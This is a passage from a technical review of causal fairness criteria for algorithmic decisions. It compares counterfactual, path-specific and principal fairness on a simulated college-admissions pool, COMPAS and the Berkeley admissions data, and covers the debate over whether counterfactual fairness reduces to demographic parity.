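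Assuming unconfoundedness also causes problems in practice. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used principal fairness to analyse a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave a judge the defendant's risk scores only if the case number was even. In preliminary data from 1,891 cases, the scores seemed to widen an existing difference in how the judge treated men and women but to have little effect on racial differences. The experiment randomized whether the judge saw the scores, but not the judge's decisions. The judge also read police affidavits and heard from lawyers, and much of that information was missing from the data, so the researchers added an analysis of how much the missing information could change their results.

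Plecko and Bareinboim raise a further objection, which applies even if monotonicity holds. In their example, doctors operate on every cancer patient above a certain severity, and at any given severity surgery saves the same proportion of men and women. Among patients whom surgery would save, seven eighths of the men receive it but only half of the women, because the men tend to be more severely ill. The policy therefore violates principal fairness, even though the doctors treat men and women with the same severity identically and can't know in advance which individual patients surgery would save. Plecko and Bareinboim propose benefit fairness instead, under which people with the same estimated benefit have the same chance of treatment whatever their group.

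This objection to principal fairness also applies to counterfactual equalized odds, because both compare people by something the decision maker cannot see at the time. An admissions committee that knows only each applicant's group and test score is in much the same position as the doctors.

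## Criteria based on changing an applicant's group

Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness limit the effect of group on the decision. Neither definition includes graduation, so a rule can pass or fail them whether or not the people it admits graduate. As before, the figures for the simulated pool follow from its equations.

### Counterfactual fairness as first defined

Kusner and colleagues wrote their definition for a predictor, which is any formula that turns information about a person into a forecast, such as a law student's first-year grades. Call the forecast Ŷ, the protected attribute (for instance race) A, the rest of the person's record X, and the background factors behind that record U. The forecast is counterfactually fair if

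P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every record x, every group a, every other group a′ and every possible forecast y. The subscript A←a′ means "after setting the group to a′ and recomputing everything downstream". Both sides condition on the person's real record, so the definition compares her with herself in another group and never with somebody else.

A fair formula can therefore give different forecasts to people with identical scores. In the coaching example from the background section, anyone who switched from the target group to the other group would score ten points higher. A fair formula then gives a 52 from the target group the same forecast as a 62 from the other group, so it can't give every 52 the same forecast.

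Kusner and colleagues considered and rejected a weaker condition, that the average prediction stay the same if everyone moved to the other group. A formula could meet it while discriminating heavily against half the members of a group, as long as it favoured the other half just as heavily.

They describe three ways to build a fair forecast, in order of increasingly strong assumptions:

1. Use only recorded facts that the protected attribute does not affect. This requires little causal knowledge, but such facts are rare. The simulated committee has none, because group affects the test score.
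2. Assume that a hidden variable, which the protected attribute does not affect, helps to produce the record. Estimate it from the record and forecast from the estimate.
3. Write an equation for each recorded variable with a personal error term, calculate each person's error terms, and forecast from those.

Kusner and colleagues tried these methods on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from college grades and the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected all three measures, which ruled out the first method. For the second, they assumed a hidden variable called knowledge. For the third, they calculated how far each student's college grades and LSAT score were above or below the values predicted from her race and sex, and used only those differences.

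The fair forecasts were somewhat less accurate. The typical error was 0.873 for a forecast that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. It was 0.929 for the forecast from knowledge and 0.918 for the forecast from differences, about 5 to 6% higher than for the forecast that used everything. Kusner and colleagues then generated artificial students from their fitted knowledge model and switched the students' race. This shifted the forecast that used everything and, to a lesser extent, the one that left out race and sex. Switching sex changed the forecasts little, because sex hardly affected grades or LSAT scores in the fitted model.

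The knowledge model makes the large assumption that knowledge has the same distribution in every race. Under this assumption, any average difference in grades between races is an effect of race on grades, not a difference in what students have learned. Someone who thinks that bad schools leave students knowing less would draw an arrow from race to knowledge, and knowledge would then no longer be a fair basis for prediction.

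### The version for admissions decisions

Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the idea to the decision itself:

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

Here X is the applicant's group and test score, which the committee sees, and D(a′) is the decision the applicant would have received in group a′. Among applicants with the same group and score, the share the college admits must equal the share it would have admitted had they all belonged to the other group.

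The single cut-off of 56 fails badly. It rejects every target-group applicant who scores 52, although in the other group those applicants would have scored about 61 on average and nearly all of them would have got in. It also admits other-group applicants who score 60, almost none of whom would have got in as members of the target group. A lottery passes, because nothing about the applicant affects her chances. No other rule passes in this pool, for reasons given in a later section.

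Silva (2024), one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, distinguishes between using it to test forecasts and using it to test decisions in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He argues that a college can forecast each applicant's grades more or less separately but cannot make offers separately, because giving one applicant a place means rejecting another. The college could make counterfactually fair forecasts and then choose a class with other aims in mind, such as a minimum intake from poor families. He admits that the 2017 paper blurred this distinction by using the word "decision" in its abstract.

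Still, applicants receive offers and rejections, not forecasts, and knowing that a college's forecast is fair would tell them little about whether its offers are. The two versions can also disagree because the law school's forecast is formally a function of knowledge, which nobody observes. In practice the school must estimate knowledge from grades and scores. If switching race shifts everyone's grades and scores by a fixed amount, the estimate stays the same, but if the shift varies from person to person, the estimate may change, and an admissions rule that uses it can fail the 2022 version.

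### Switching one path and leaving the rest

Path-specific fairness requires a choice of paths, and Nilforoshan and colleagues choose the path from group to opportunity to score to decision. The calculation runs the equations twice with the same random numbers, first with the applicant's real group and then with the group changed. The second run computes each variable using the changed values of causes whose arrows to it lie on the path and the real values of all its other causes.

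| Variable | Real run | Switched run | How the switched run gets its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | target | other | The path starts here |
| Opportunity | 0.5 | 1.5 | Uses the switched group |
| Preparation | 0.8 | 0.8 | Uses her real opportunity of 0.5, because the arrow from opportunity to preparation is off the path |
| Score | 58.4 | 63.2 | Uses switched opportunity and real preparation |
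| Decision | d(target, 58.4) | d(target, 63.2) | Uses the switched score but her real group, because the direct arrow from group to decision is off the path |

In the last row, the committee in the switched run sees a target-group applicant with a score of 63.2, whereas under full counterfactual fairness it would see an other-group applicant with 68.7. Nilforoshan and colleagues give a reason for wanting the path-specific version: keeping the applicant's real group lets a college practise affirmative action openly and still guard against any unfairness the test adds.

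The switched Rosa has the other group's opportunity when she takes the test and her own group's opportunity when she learns. No change to her opportunity could produce this combination, since one variable cannot have two values at once. The computer can still simulate it using the equations.

In symbols, for a set of paths Π, the criterion is

E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W]

where D_{Π,A,a′} is the decision from the switched run and W is the information that defines which applicants to group together. If Π contains every path from group to decision and W is everything the committee sees, this is counterfactual fairness again.

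The choice of W determines which admission rates must match before and after the switch. In the simulation, W is group and score together. Under the cut-off of 56, none of the target-group applicants with a score of 52 get in, but slightly more than half would after the switch along the path. If W were group alone, the college would need to compare only overall admission rates. The cut-off admits 31% of the target group, and would admit about 44% after the switch along this path and 60% after a switch along every path. A rule could equalize these overall rates and still treat applicants at particular scores very differently.

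### Which routes are legitimate

A college might object to the path through the test because the points it adds reflect coaching or cultural bias in the questions rather than readiness for college. In the simulation, changing Rosa's group along that path raises her score but not her chance of graduating, which improves only if her preparation changes too. A committee that wants to admit students who will graduate therefore has a reason to consider preparation, regardless of its cause.

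But target-group applicants did not choose their schools. Kusner and colleagues give an example about loans in which prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, who then default more often because they have no job. A bank that lends according to true default risk passes the employers' prejudice on to the borrower. By the same reasoning, a college that counts preparation passes on the effects of whatever the schools did, and both routes are illegitimate.

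Silva, who defends this stricter view, acknowledges that an applicant whose preparation was poor for unfair reasons is still poorly prepared, and that admitting her may not help her if she drops out with debts. He answers that institutions could bear more of the burden when students fail, for instance by making it easy to transfer from a demanding programme to one that suits the student better. That seems right, but it makes the fairness of the admissions rule depend on arrangements outside the rule. Where no such help exists, the case for counting preparation is much stronger.

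### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A college may also want to know how much of the gap between its groups each route produces. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) provides a general way to divide up the gap. It sorts all variables into four kinds: the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators (which the attribute may affect) and confounders (which vary with the attribute but aren't affected by it). The direct effect runs straight from attribute to outcome, the indirect effect runs through mediators, and the spurious effect comes from confounders. For example, if one group happens to live mostly in a region with bad schools, region could produce a gap even though belonging to the group has no causal effect. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that spurious effects come causally before the attribute.

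Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim had already found a formula in 2018 under which the three parts add up to the whole gap. It goes from one group's admission rate to the other's in three steps. The table applies the formula to two rules in the simulated pool. The first uses a single cut-off of 56. The second admits half of each group, with a cut-off of about 59 for the other group and 50 for the target group.

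| Applicants | Single cut-off | Two cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Other group, as it is | 60% | 50% |
| Target group, had its members belonged to the other group | 60% | 50% |
| Target group with its own scores, but labelled as the other group | 31% | 23% |
| Target group, as it is | 31% | 50% |

The changes from one row to the next are, in order, the spurious, indirect and direct effects. The spurious effect is zero because the computer assigns groups at random. Under the single cut-off, the whole 29-point gap is indirect. With two cut-offs, a direct advantage of 27 points cancels an indirect disadvantage of the same size, so there is no overall gap. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a predictor to have no overall gap almost never removes the separate effects.

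Their framework follows American discrimination law. The direct effect corresponds to disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of her group, and the other two effects correspond to disparate impact. The law excuses some disparate impact as "business necessity", so a follow-up, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), requires an effect to be zero only if business necessity does not excuse it.

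They illustrate why the split matters with a simplified version of the Berkeley case, in which men are 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted. In the true model, men are 20 points more likely to apply to science departments, whose admission rate is 70 points higher, and this produces the 14-point gap (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). In a rival model that the plaintiffs present in court, department has no effect and the university raises men's chance of admission by 14 points, which produces the same overall gap. In this case, admissions records could distinguish the two models, because only the rival model predicts a gap between men and women within each department.

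The split is too coarse for the admissions example. Preparation and opportunity are both mediators, so the paths through coaching and learning both count as indirect. About 13 of the 29 points come from the path through the test alone when the calculation starts from the target group as it is. A college that objects to that path but accepts the other needs the path-specific calculation.

### A method that keeps the permitted effects

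Removing an unfair effect from a forecast can distort the effects that should stay. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, build on Plečko and Bareinboim's work to address this problem, mainly for continuous attributes such as age. Comparing every pair of ages is laborious, so they use slopes, which measure how fast the forecast changes as one variable changes. The slope must be zero along forbidden causal paths and match the real process along permitted ones, so that the forecast neither overstates nor understates the influence of legitimate factors.

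Researchers trained neural networks on artificial data in which the forbidden attribute lowered the outcome by one unit and each of two permitted variables raised it by one. Penalizing only the slope for the forbidden attribute pushed that slope to zero, but it also reduced the weight of each permitted variable by about half, because both were correlated with the attribute and could serve as proxies for it. Adding a penalty for wrong slopes on the permitted variables reduced this problem.

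Edström and colleagues prove that a forecast can meet both requirements only if the forbidden variable does not alter the effect of the permitted one. In a second set of artificial data, where the outcome was the product of the three variables, enforcing one requirement more strictly made the forecasts violate the other more. The same conflict arises with the simulated test score. Its equation contains the product of opportunity and preparation, so an extra point of preparation raises the score more for an applicant with more opportunity. A forecast that ignores opportunity therefore cannot give preparation its true weight for every applicant.

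### What it means to change someone's race

As the background section noted, it is unclear what changing a real applicant's race would mean. It could mean changing her skin colour, her name, her parents or the town she grew up in. Nilforoshan and colleagues cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's work on this difficulty. Going to worse schools may also be part of what it is to belong to a certain racial group in a certain society, rather than an effect of belonging to it. If so, the arrow from group to opportunity would not represent a cause, and it would make no sense to ask how the applicant would have done had her race alone been different.

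One reply is to study perceived race, which an experiment can change. This captures the direct effect of group on the decision, but little else. The cut-off of 56 ignores group, so relabelling an application changes nothing and the rule passes. Changing an applicant's group and everything it affects, including coaching, would reverse a great many of the rule's decisions, and a test based on perceived race misses this.

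Kusner and colleagues reply more broadly that "changing race" is shorthand for a bundle of specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva dismisses the objection as a "zombie" and repeats a textbook's jibe that many of the statisticians who say race cannot be a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race affects SAT scores. The jibe doesn't show that the objection is wrong.

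The idea of a bundle works well in the simulation, where the bundle contains only opportunity. Moving an applicant from the target group to the other group raises opportunity by one unit and changes nothing else before the committee meets. "What if Rosa had belonged to the other group?" means "what if she had had one more unit of opportunity?", which a school district could try to provide. In real life, somebody has to decide what goes into the bundle, and people who choose differently will compute different counterfactuals. The reply gives the criterion a meaning, but the criterion then concerns the listed components of race, and its value depends on how well they were chosen.

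### Counterfactual scores that no experiment can check

Suppose everyone agreed on what changing groups means. There would still be a problem, and Silva sets it out with a simple example. Each person has two potential scores, one for each group, and only one of them ever comes into existence. Both scores follow normal distributions, and the correlation between them is ρ. The forecast is the number of standard deviations by which a person's score exceeds her own group's average. Its distribution is the same in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. (Whether the two criteria are equivalent is a dispute that the next section covers.)

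Whether the forecast formula is counterfactually fair depends on ρ. In the simulated pool, a target-group applicant who scores 62.5 is one standard deviation above her group's average. If ρ is 1, she would have scored 73.3 in the other group, also one standard deviation above average, so her forecast would have been the same and the formula is fair. If ρ is 0.5, applicants like her would have scored about 67 on average in the other group, with a wide spread. Their forecasts would have been half a standard deviation lower on average, so the formula is unfair.

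No data can reveal ρ, because even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups, if one were possible, would show only one score per person. It would give the average and spread of scores in each group, but not how the two scores a person would get in the different groups are related.

The simulation avoids this problem by assuming that each applicant keeps her test-day luck when she switches groups, which makes the correlation between her two scores about 0.99. If each applicant instead had a separate luck term for each group, every distribution of scores and the result of every experiment would stay the same, but the correlation would fall to about 0.67. Rosa's score in the other group would then be 65.9 on average, give or take seven points due to the separate luck term, instead of exactly 68.7. It is hard to say which version is more realistic, and no measurement could settle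 it.

In 2017, Kusner and colleagues called counterfactual assumptions "in general unfalsifiable" and advised treating the equations as provisional conjectures. They also suggested using several competing models and requiring the forecast to be approximately fair in all of them.

Some conclusions hold under weaker assumptions. One requires only that nobody would score lower in the other group than in the target group, and that a forecast rises with both of a person's potential scores. Silva shows that the forecast must then rank a target-group applicant at least as high as an other-group applicant with the same actual score. This supports giving credit for disadvantage but does not determine how much.

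Another approach, *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025), spares the user from choosing a causal model. It uses a neural network trained on datasets from about 1.5 million artificial causal models. Each dataset contained the effects of a protected attribute, and the network learned to predict the outcomes that would have occurred without those effects. A user gives the network a real dataset and specifies which column is the protected attribute. Silva's argument still applies, because two causal models that generate identical data give the network identical input. Its answer therefore depends on which kinds of causal model were common in its training.

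### Bounding the answer

If several causal models fit the data, a researcher can keep them all and report the range of their results. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does this in three stages. First, an algorithm uses background knowledge to help find the causal diagrams that agree with the data. A second algorithm then draws thousands of sets of equations and hidden factors that fit both diagram and data, and calculates the effect of interest in each. Finally, the researcher reports the interval that contains 95% of the results. In a test on 50,000 simulated people, the intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values.

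They then examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They counted scores above 5 as high. The table gives each effect's contribution, in percentage points, to the gap in the share of defendants with high scores.

| Comparison | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants minus all others | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
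| Men minus women | 6.3 | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |

The method contributes little to the narrow interval for race, because the diagram that Rho and colleagues settled on has no causal route from race to score. The spurious effect must then equal the whole gap, and the interval reflects only the uncertainty of estimating that gap. The lack of a causal route also means that COMPAS automatically passes counterfactual fairness for race. However, their own introductory example includes a route from race to criminal record, through judges who treat the same conduct more strictly. Adding that route to the diagram could change the result, and the bounds do not account for this possibility. Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect of this size should count as unfair anyway.

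When the diagram includes fewer assumptions, the intervals are wide, and several include both positive and negative effects. Wide intervals can still be informative. Rho and colleagues also bounded the quantity in Kusner and colleagues' definition, which compares people with the same record. Women who had at most two prior offences and faced a misdemeanour charge would have been 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score had they been men. Women who had more than two prior offences and faced a felony charge would have been 2 to 41 percentage points less likely. Neither interval includes zero, so if the diagram is right, COMPAS very probably fails counterfactual fairness for sex, although nobody can determine what score any particular woman would have received.

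Bounds are much more useful for detecting a violation than for ruling one out, because an interval that includes zero is compatible with both a fair rule and a very unfair one. The 95% intervals also exclude some models that fit the data as well as the included ones, and the true model could be one of those excluded.

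## How the criteria disagree about the same admissions rule

Four admissions rules, each filling half as many places as there are applicants, show how far the verdicts of the five criteria can differ.

- **One score cut-off.** Everyone who scores above 56 gets in, which is 31% of the target group and 60% of the other group.
- **Two score cut-offs.** The bar is about 50 for the target group and 59 for the other group, so half of each group gets in.
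- **One cut-off on predicted graduation.** The committee works out each applicant's chance of graduating from her group and score, and admits everyone above about 63%. This amounts to a score of about 58 in the target group and 55 in the other, because a high score in the target group is more likely to include good luck. It admits 27% and 62%.
- **A lottery.** Everyone has a 50% chance.

The verdicts in the table are all derived here from the simulation's equations. Nilforoshan and colleagues state only that a lottery satisfies every criterion except counterfactual predictive parity. The first three rows give the target group's figure and then the other group's, and each criterion requires the two to match. The last two rows give the share of target-group applicants whose decision would change if their group did, and each criterion requires that share to be zero.

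| Criterion and comparison | One score cut-off | Two score cut-offs | Predicted graduation | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictive parity: rejected applicants who would have graduated | Fails: 40%, 49% | Fails: 34%, 52% | Fails: 41%, 48% | Fails: 50%, 68% |
| Counterfactual equalized odds: would-be graduates admitted | Fails: 46%, 71% | Fails: 66%, 61% | Fails: 40%, 73% | Passes: 50%, 50% |
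| Principal fairness: admitted among those who graduate only if admitted | Fails: 30%, 52% | Fails: 52%, 41% | Fails: 25%, 55% | Passes: 50%, 50% |
| Counterfactual fairness: decisions that change with group | Fails: 29% | Fails: 4% | Fails: 35% | Passes: 0% |
| Path-specific fairness: decisions that change through the test route | Fails: 13% | Fails: 13% | Fails: 13% | Passes: 0% |

Counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness also require other comparisons to match, but a rule fails either criterion if even one comparison doesn't match. The lottery passes those other comparisons too.

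### Opposite complaints about one rule

The criteria that the single cut-off fails don't all call for the same change. Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, those from the target group are much less likely to get in than those from the other group, so a college trying to meet counterfactual equalized odds would admit more of the target group. But among rejected applicants, those from the other group would more often have graduated, so a college trying to meet counterfactual predictive parity would admit fewer of the target group.

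With two cut-offs, target-group applicants are more likely to be admitted than other applicants, both among those who would graduate and among those who would not (34% against 27% for the latter). Both criteria now call for a higher cut-off for the target group. Counterfactual fairness gives almost no reason to move it in either direction. Moving applicants out of the target group would raise their scores by nine points on average, which equals the gap between the cut-offs, so most would get the same decision. The rule violates counterfactual fairness only because some applicants near the cut-off would gain more than nine points and others less.

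The same rule has a larger problem under path-specific fairness. A target-group applicant who scores 48 misses her group's cut-off of 50. Switching her group along the test route alone would raise her score to about 52. She would usually pass, because the calculation keeps her real group at the decision step and so the cut-off stays at 50. Lowering the cut-off would not help, because other applicants would then score a few points below the new one.

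The lottery ignores applications and fails only counterfactual predictive parity, because its rejected applicants resemble the whole pool. The predicted-graduation rule uses the committee's information to admit the applicants most likely to graduate, yet it fails all five criteria and has the largest gaps in three rows of the table. The number of criteria a rule passes is therefore a poor guide to how well it serves anyone.

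### What each criterion holds fixed

Counterfactual predictive parity compares outcomes across groups among applicants who received the same decision, while counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness compare decisions across groups among applicants with the same outcomes. Counterfactual fairness compares an applicant's decision with the one she would have received had her group been different. Path-specific fairness makes the same comparison but lets the change in group affect the decision only along a chosen causal path.

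A little algebra shows why the first two clash. Let p be the share of a group that would graduate if admitted, q₁ the admission rate among these would-be graduates, and q₀ the rate among everyone else in the group. Among the group's rejected applicants, the odds of being a would-be graduate are

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]

Counterfactual equalized odds makes q₁ and q₀ the same in both groups. The second factor is then the same too, but the first is 1 in the target group and about 2.1 in the other. Whatever the common rates are, rejected applicants from the other group will therefore have about 2.1 times the odds of being would-be graduates as those from the target group. No rule available to this committee can meet both criteria, because the only exceptions are to admit every would-be graduate, for whom there aren't enough places, or to admit everyone who would not graduate, whom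 the committee cannot identify and would have little reason to favour.

Researchers had already found this conflict among non-causal criteria. Kilbertus and colleagues summarize results showing that an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration unless the groups have the same rate of good outcomes. Calibration means that people with the same predicted risk have good outcomes at the same rate in each group. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* notes that using potential outcomes doesn't remove the conflict, because Y(1) takes the place of the observed outcome.

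*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) argues, by contrast, that causal versions of these criteria do not fundamentally conflict. It proves that some classifier satisfies both causal equalized odds and causal predictive parity if group membership has no average effect on the outcome. This condition plays the same role as equal graduation rates in the older results. The theorem is correct, but its condition excludes the inequality that causes the conflict. The condition fails in the simulated pool, where moving the target group's members to the other group would raise their graduation rate after admission from 50% to 68%.

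The other four criteria are compatible in a strict sense, since a lottery meets all of them. Two of them, principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds, are closely related. Imai and Jiang prove that the first implies the second if, among people with the same value of the potential outcome that the second uses, the other potential outcome is unrelated to group. This condition nearly holds in the simulated pool, where among applicants who would graduate if admitted, similar shares of both groups would graduate even if rejected.

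Compatibility between the criteria is of little use if the only rule that satisfies them all is one that nobody wants. Nilforoshan and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier impossibility results, which showed conflicts between fairness criteria, by showing how each criterion conflicts with what the college and its applicants stand to gain.

### Is counterfactual fairness only demographic parity?

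The rule with two cut-offs admits half of each group, so it meets demographic parity exactly, and it comes close to counterfactual fairness. The lottery meets both. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are in effect the same. If so, the considerable work of building causal models would add nothing to a check for demographic parity.

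The first half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument derives demographic parity from counterfactual fairness. It starts from a counterfactually fair forecast built on hidden traits, such as the law students' "knowledge" in the previous section, which they assume are independent of group. Counterfactual fairness says that, for people with a given record, setting their group to a different value doesn't change the distribution of forecasts. Averaging over all the records in a group extends this result to the whole group. Because the hidden traits have the same distribution in every group, every group must receive the same distribution of forecasts, as demographic parity requires.

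The second half of the argument proves the converse. It starts with any forecast that satisfies demographic parity, treats that forecast as the hidden trait, and sets the new forecast equal to the trait. Demographic parity guarantees that this supposed trait is independent of group. In a causal model where group does not affect the trait, switching someone's group does not change her forecast, so the forecast is counterfactually fair.

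They also ran six methods on the law school data. Three were their versions of the methods in the original counterfactual fairness paper, and one was an ordinary regression that used all the variables. The other two were simple corrections that convert a person's standing within her own group, measured in standard deviations or as a percentile, into the same standing in the whole population. The p-values come from a test of whether the four combinations of race and sex received similar forecasts, and a tiny value means they did not.

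| Method | Typical error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Uses everything, including race and sex | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Leaves out race and sex | 0.933 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Forecasts from hidden knowledge | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Forecasts from differences | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Correction by standard deviations | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Correction by percentiles | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The simple corrections equalized the groups at least as well as the knowledge model and were more accurate. They also kept the order within each group, while the causal methods considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter consider a stable order a sign of a trustworthy method. They report similar findings on loan data and artificial health data.

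Silva replied that the first half holds only in a special case and that the second half is wrong. Counterfactual fairness lets a prediction use anything that group membership does not affect, including variables that come before it in the causal diagram. Suppose applicants from one region are more likely to belong to the target group, but group membership does not affect where anyone lives. A college that admitted applicants by region would satisfy counterfactual fairness but admit the groups at different rates, which violates demographic parity. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple link to demographic parity either.

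Silva argues that the second half mistakenly treats a mathematical construction as a cause. Calling a forecast a hidden trait doesn't change how an applicant would have scored in the other group. His counterexample with two potential scores, described in the previous section, is a forecast that satisfies demographic parity but is unfair whenever the two scores are imperfectly correlated.

Under the rule with two cut-offs, switching groups would change the decision for about 4% of the target group if each applicant keeps the same luck, and for roughly a quarter if she has separate luck in each group. Demographic parity holds in both cases. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if switching groups added the same number of points for everyone, cut-offs separated by that number would leave every decision unchanged.

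Silva also criticizes the experiments. The method based on differences is counterfactually fair if its causal model is right, so its unequal forecasts suggest that the model was wrong, not that the definition failed. The version that drops race and sex was not one of the original methods, which allowed only information that race and sex do not affect. The simple corrections preserve order by construction. First-year grades are so hard to predict that even an ordinary regression ranks students quite differently from their actual results, and it is not obvious why a fair method should rank students in the same order as an unfair one.

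Much of the disagreement is about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they start with only a forecast and may build any model around it. They show that some model makes the forecast fair, while Silva shows that another model that fits the data equally well generally makes it unfair. Both claims can be true, but Silva's argument is stronger on this point. A rejected applicant wants to know how her group affected her chances in the actual world, and she cannot learn that from a model invented to produce a favourable answer.

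The claim in the title has spread more widely than the reply to it. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the equivalence between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity as an established result and treats it as a drawback of counterfactual fairness. An example in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what the equivalence would overlook. A university could satisfy demographic parity by admitting men and women at equal rates, even if it admitted only women who had faced few barriers.

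Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are still linked in a narrower sense. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) assumes that a person's luck is drawn afresh when her group changes, and that a hidden trait can be recovered from her record and group. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same trait value. This is much stricter than overall parity, and the simulated committee could not use it directly because one test score doesn't reveal an applicant's opportunity or preparation.

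The first half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument also provides a test when nothing affects both group and the decision. In that case, unequal admission rates prove that a rule violates counterfactual fairness, but equal rates don't show whether it does. Otherwise, the verdict depends on the causal model. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, treats this as a general feature of fairness judgements: two observers with different causal models may find that the same criterion is violated to different degrees.

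### Berkeley's figures under several models

The University of California's graduate admissions for 1973 are a real example of the one-way test. The admissions gap between men and women disappeared within departments. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data vanishes or reverses when the data are split up.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* begins with a model in which sex affects the choice of department, both may affect the admission decision, and no hidden factor affects any two of the three. Under this model, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant's chance of admission would be the same had her sex been different, even if she would then have chosen a different department. Because nothing in the model affects both sex and admission, the women's admission rate had they been men would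 equal the men's actual rate. A counterfactually fair rule must therefore admit women and men at the same rate. Berkeley admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, so under this model its admissions fail both criteria.

The admissions decisions would fail counterfactual fairness even if every department treated men and women identically, and in this sense the criterion reproduces the paradox. Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants to know, because the criterion correctly detects that sex affected admission by some route but cannot show whether the admissions committees were responsible.

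A version of the criterion that keeps each applicant's department fixed concerns the admissions committees' decisions. In the same model, the test is whether men and women have equal admission rates within each department, and the Berkeley data give no good reason to reject equality. But the data cannot show that the university was fair, because sex could affect decisions in ways that happen to cancel out in the admission rates. The paper therefore describes fairness in this case as "undecidable".

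The model's other weakness is that it includes no hidden factors. The statistician William Kruskal objected at the time that something like state of residence might affect both where people applied and whether they got in. Technical skill could do the same. Comparing men and women within a department would then be misleading, because the men and women who chose it might differ in skill.

The paper therefore allows for such a factor and derives a different test. For each department, the test adds the share of all men who applied there and got in to the share of all women who applied there and were rejected. If sex has no direct effect on decisions, this total cannot exceed 1, and the same holds with men and women swapped. In a million draws from the range of probabilities that fit the data for the six largest departments, no total exceeded 1. But the paper's estimates put every total below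 0.4. A department's two totals add up to the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did, so that sum is below 0.8. No pattern of decisions, however biased, could then have pushed a total above 1, so passing this test is almost no evidence of fairness.

The paper repeats the exercise with 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university, where 6.57% of men and 3.68% of women graduated with distinction. The gap persists within academic fields. The paper concludes that the awards were unfair if there are no hidden factors. If a hidden factor may affect both field and award, the same records cannot establish whether the awards were fair.

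## The best admissions rule under each criterion

Most of the criteria allow many different admissions rules. For example, a lottery and many rules that use test scores all satisfy counterfactual equalized odds. Judging a criterion by its consequences therefore requires finding the best rule that satisfies it. Nilforoshan and colleagues computed these rules for the simulated pool. For each of the five criteria, they found that the college could have had both more graduates and more target-group students by ignoring the criterion.

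### The objective

They give each admitted applicant the value

u(x) = r(x) + λ · 1(target group)

Here r(x) is the chance that an applicant whose group and score are x would graduate if admitted, and 1(target group) is 1 for members of the target group and 0 for everyone else. The best rule is the one whose admitted students have the highest total value. In their slides, Nilforoshan and colleagues describe this total as the number of degrees plus λ times the number of students admitted from the target group.

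A committee with λ = 0 cares only about how many students graduate. The experiment uses λ = 1/4, so the committee would accept one fewer graduate in exchange for more than four extra target-group students. It therefore values a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating as much as an applicant outside the group with a 75% chance.

People disagree about λ, the weight given to admitting target-group students, so the study considers every λ of zero or more. One rule dominates another if it is better at every such λ. It must therefore produce more graduates, because λ may be zero, and admit at least as many target-group students, because λ may be very large. The rules that no other rule dominates form the efficient frontier.

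### Finding the best rule with a linear program

A linear program is an optimization problem in which the objective and all the limits are sums of unknowns multiplied by known numbers. Computers solve such problems quickly even with many thousands of unknowns. To set one up, divide the applicants into types, such as "target group, 58 points". The unknowns are the admission probabilities dᵢ, one for each type i. If pᵢ is the share of all applicants who are of type i, the problem is to

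maximize Σ dᵢ·pᵢ·uᵢ, subject to Σ dᵢ·pᵢ ≤ ½ and 0 ≤ dᵢ ≤ 1.

Each fairness criterion adds equations. Counterfactual equalized odds adds two. One says that the admission rate among would-be graduates is the same in both groups:

Σ dᵢ·gᵢ (over target-group types) = Σ dᵢ·gᵢ (over other-group types)

where gᵢ is the share of a group's would-be graduates who are of type i. The other equation does the same for applicants who would not graduate. Principal fairness adds one such equation for each stratum, which makes three in this pool.

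Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness add one equation for every type of applicant:

dᵢ = Σ dⱼ·cᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the probability that an applicant of type i would have been of type j after the switch of group. These criteria therefore impose as many equations as there are unknowns, which leaves the college almost no freedom.

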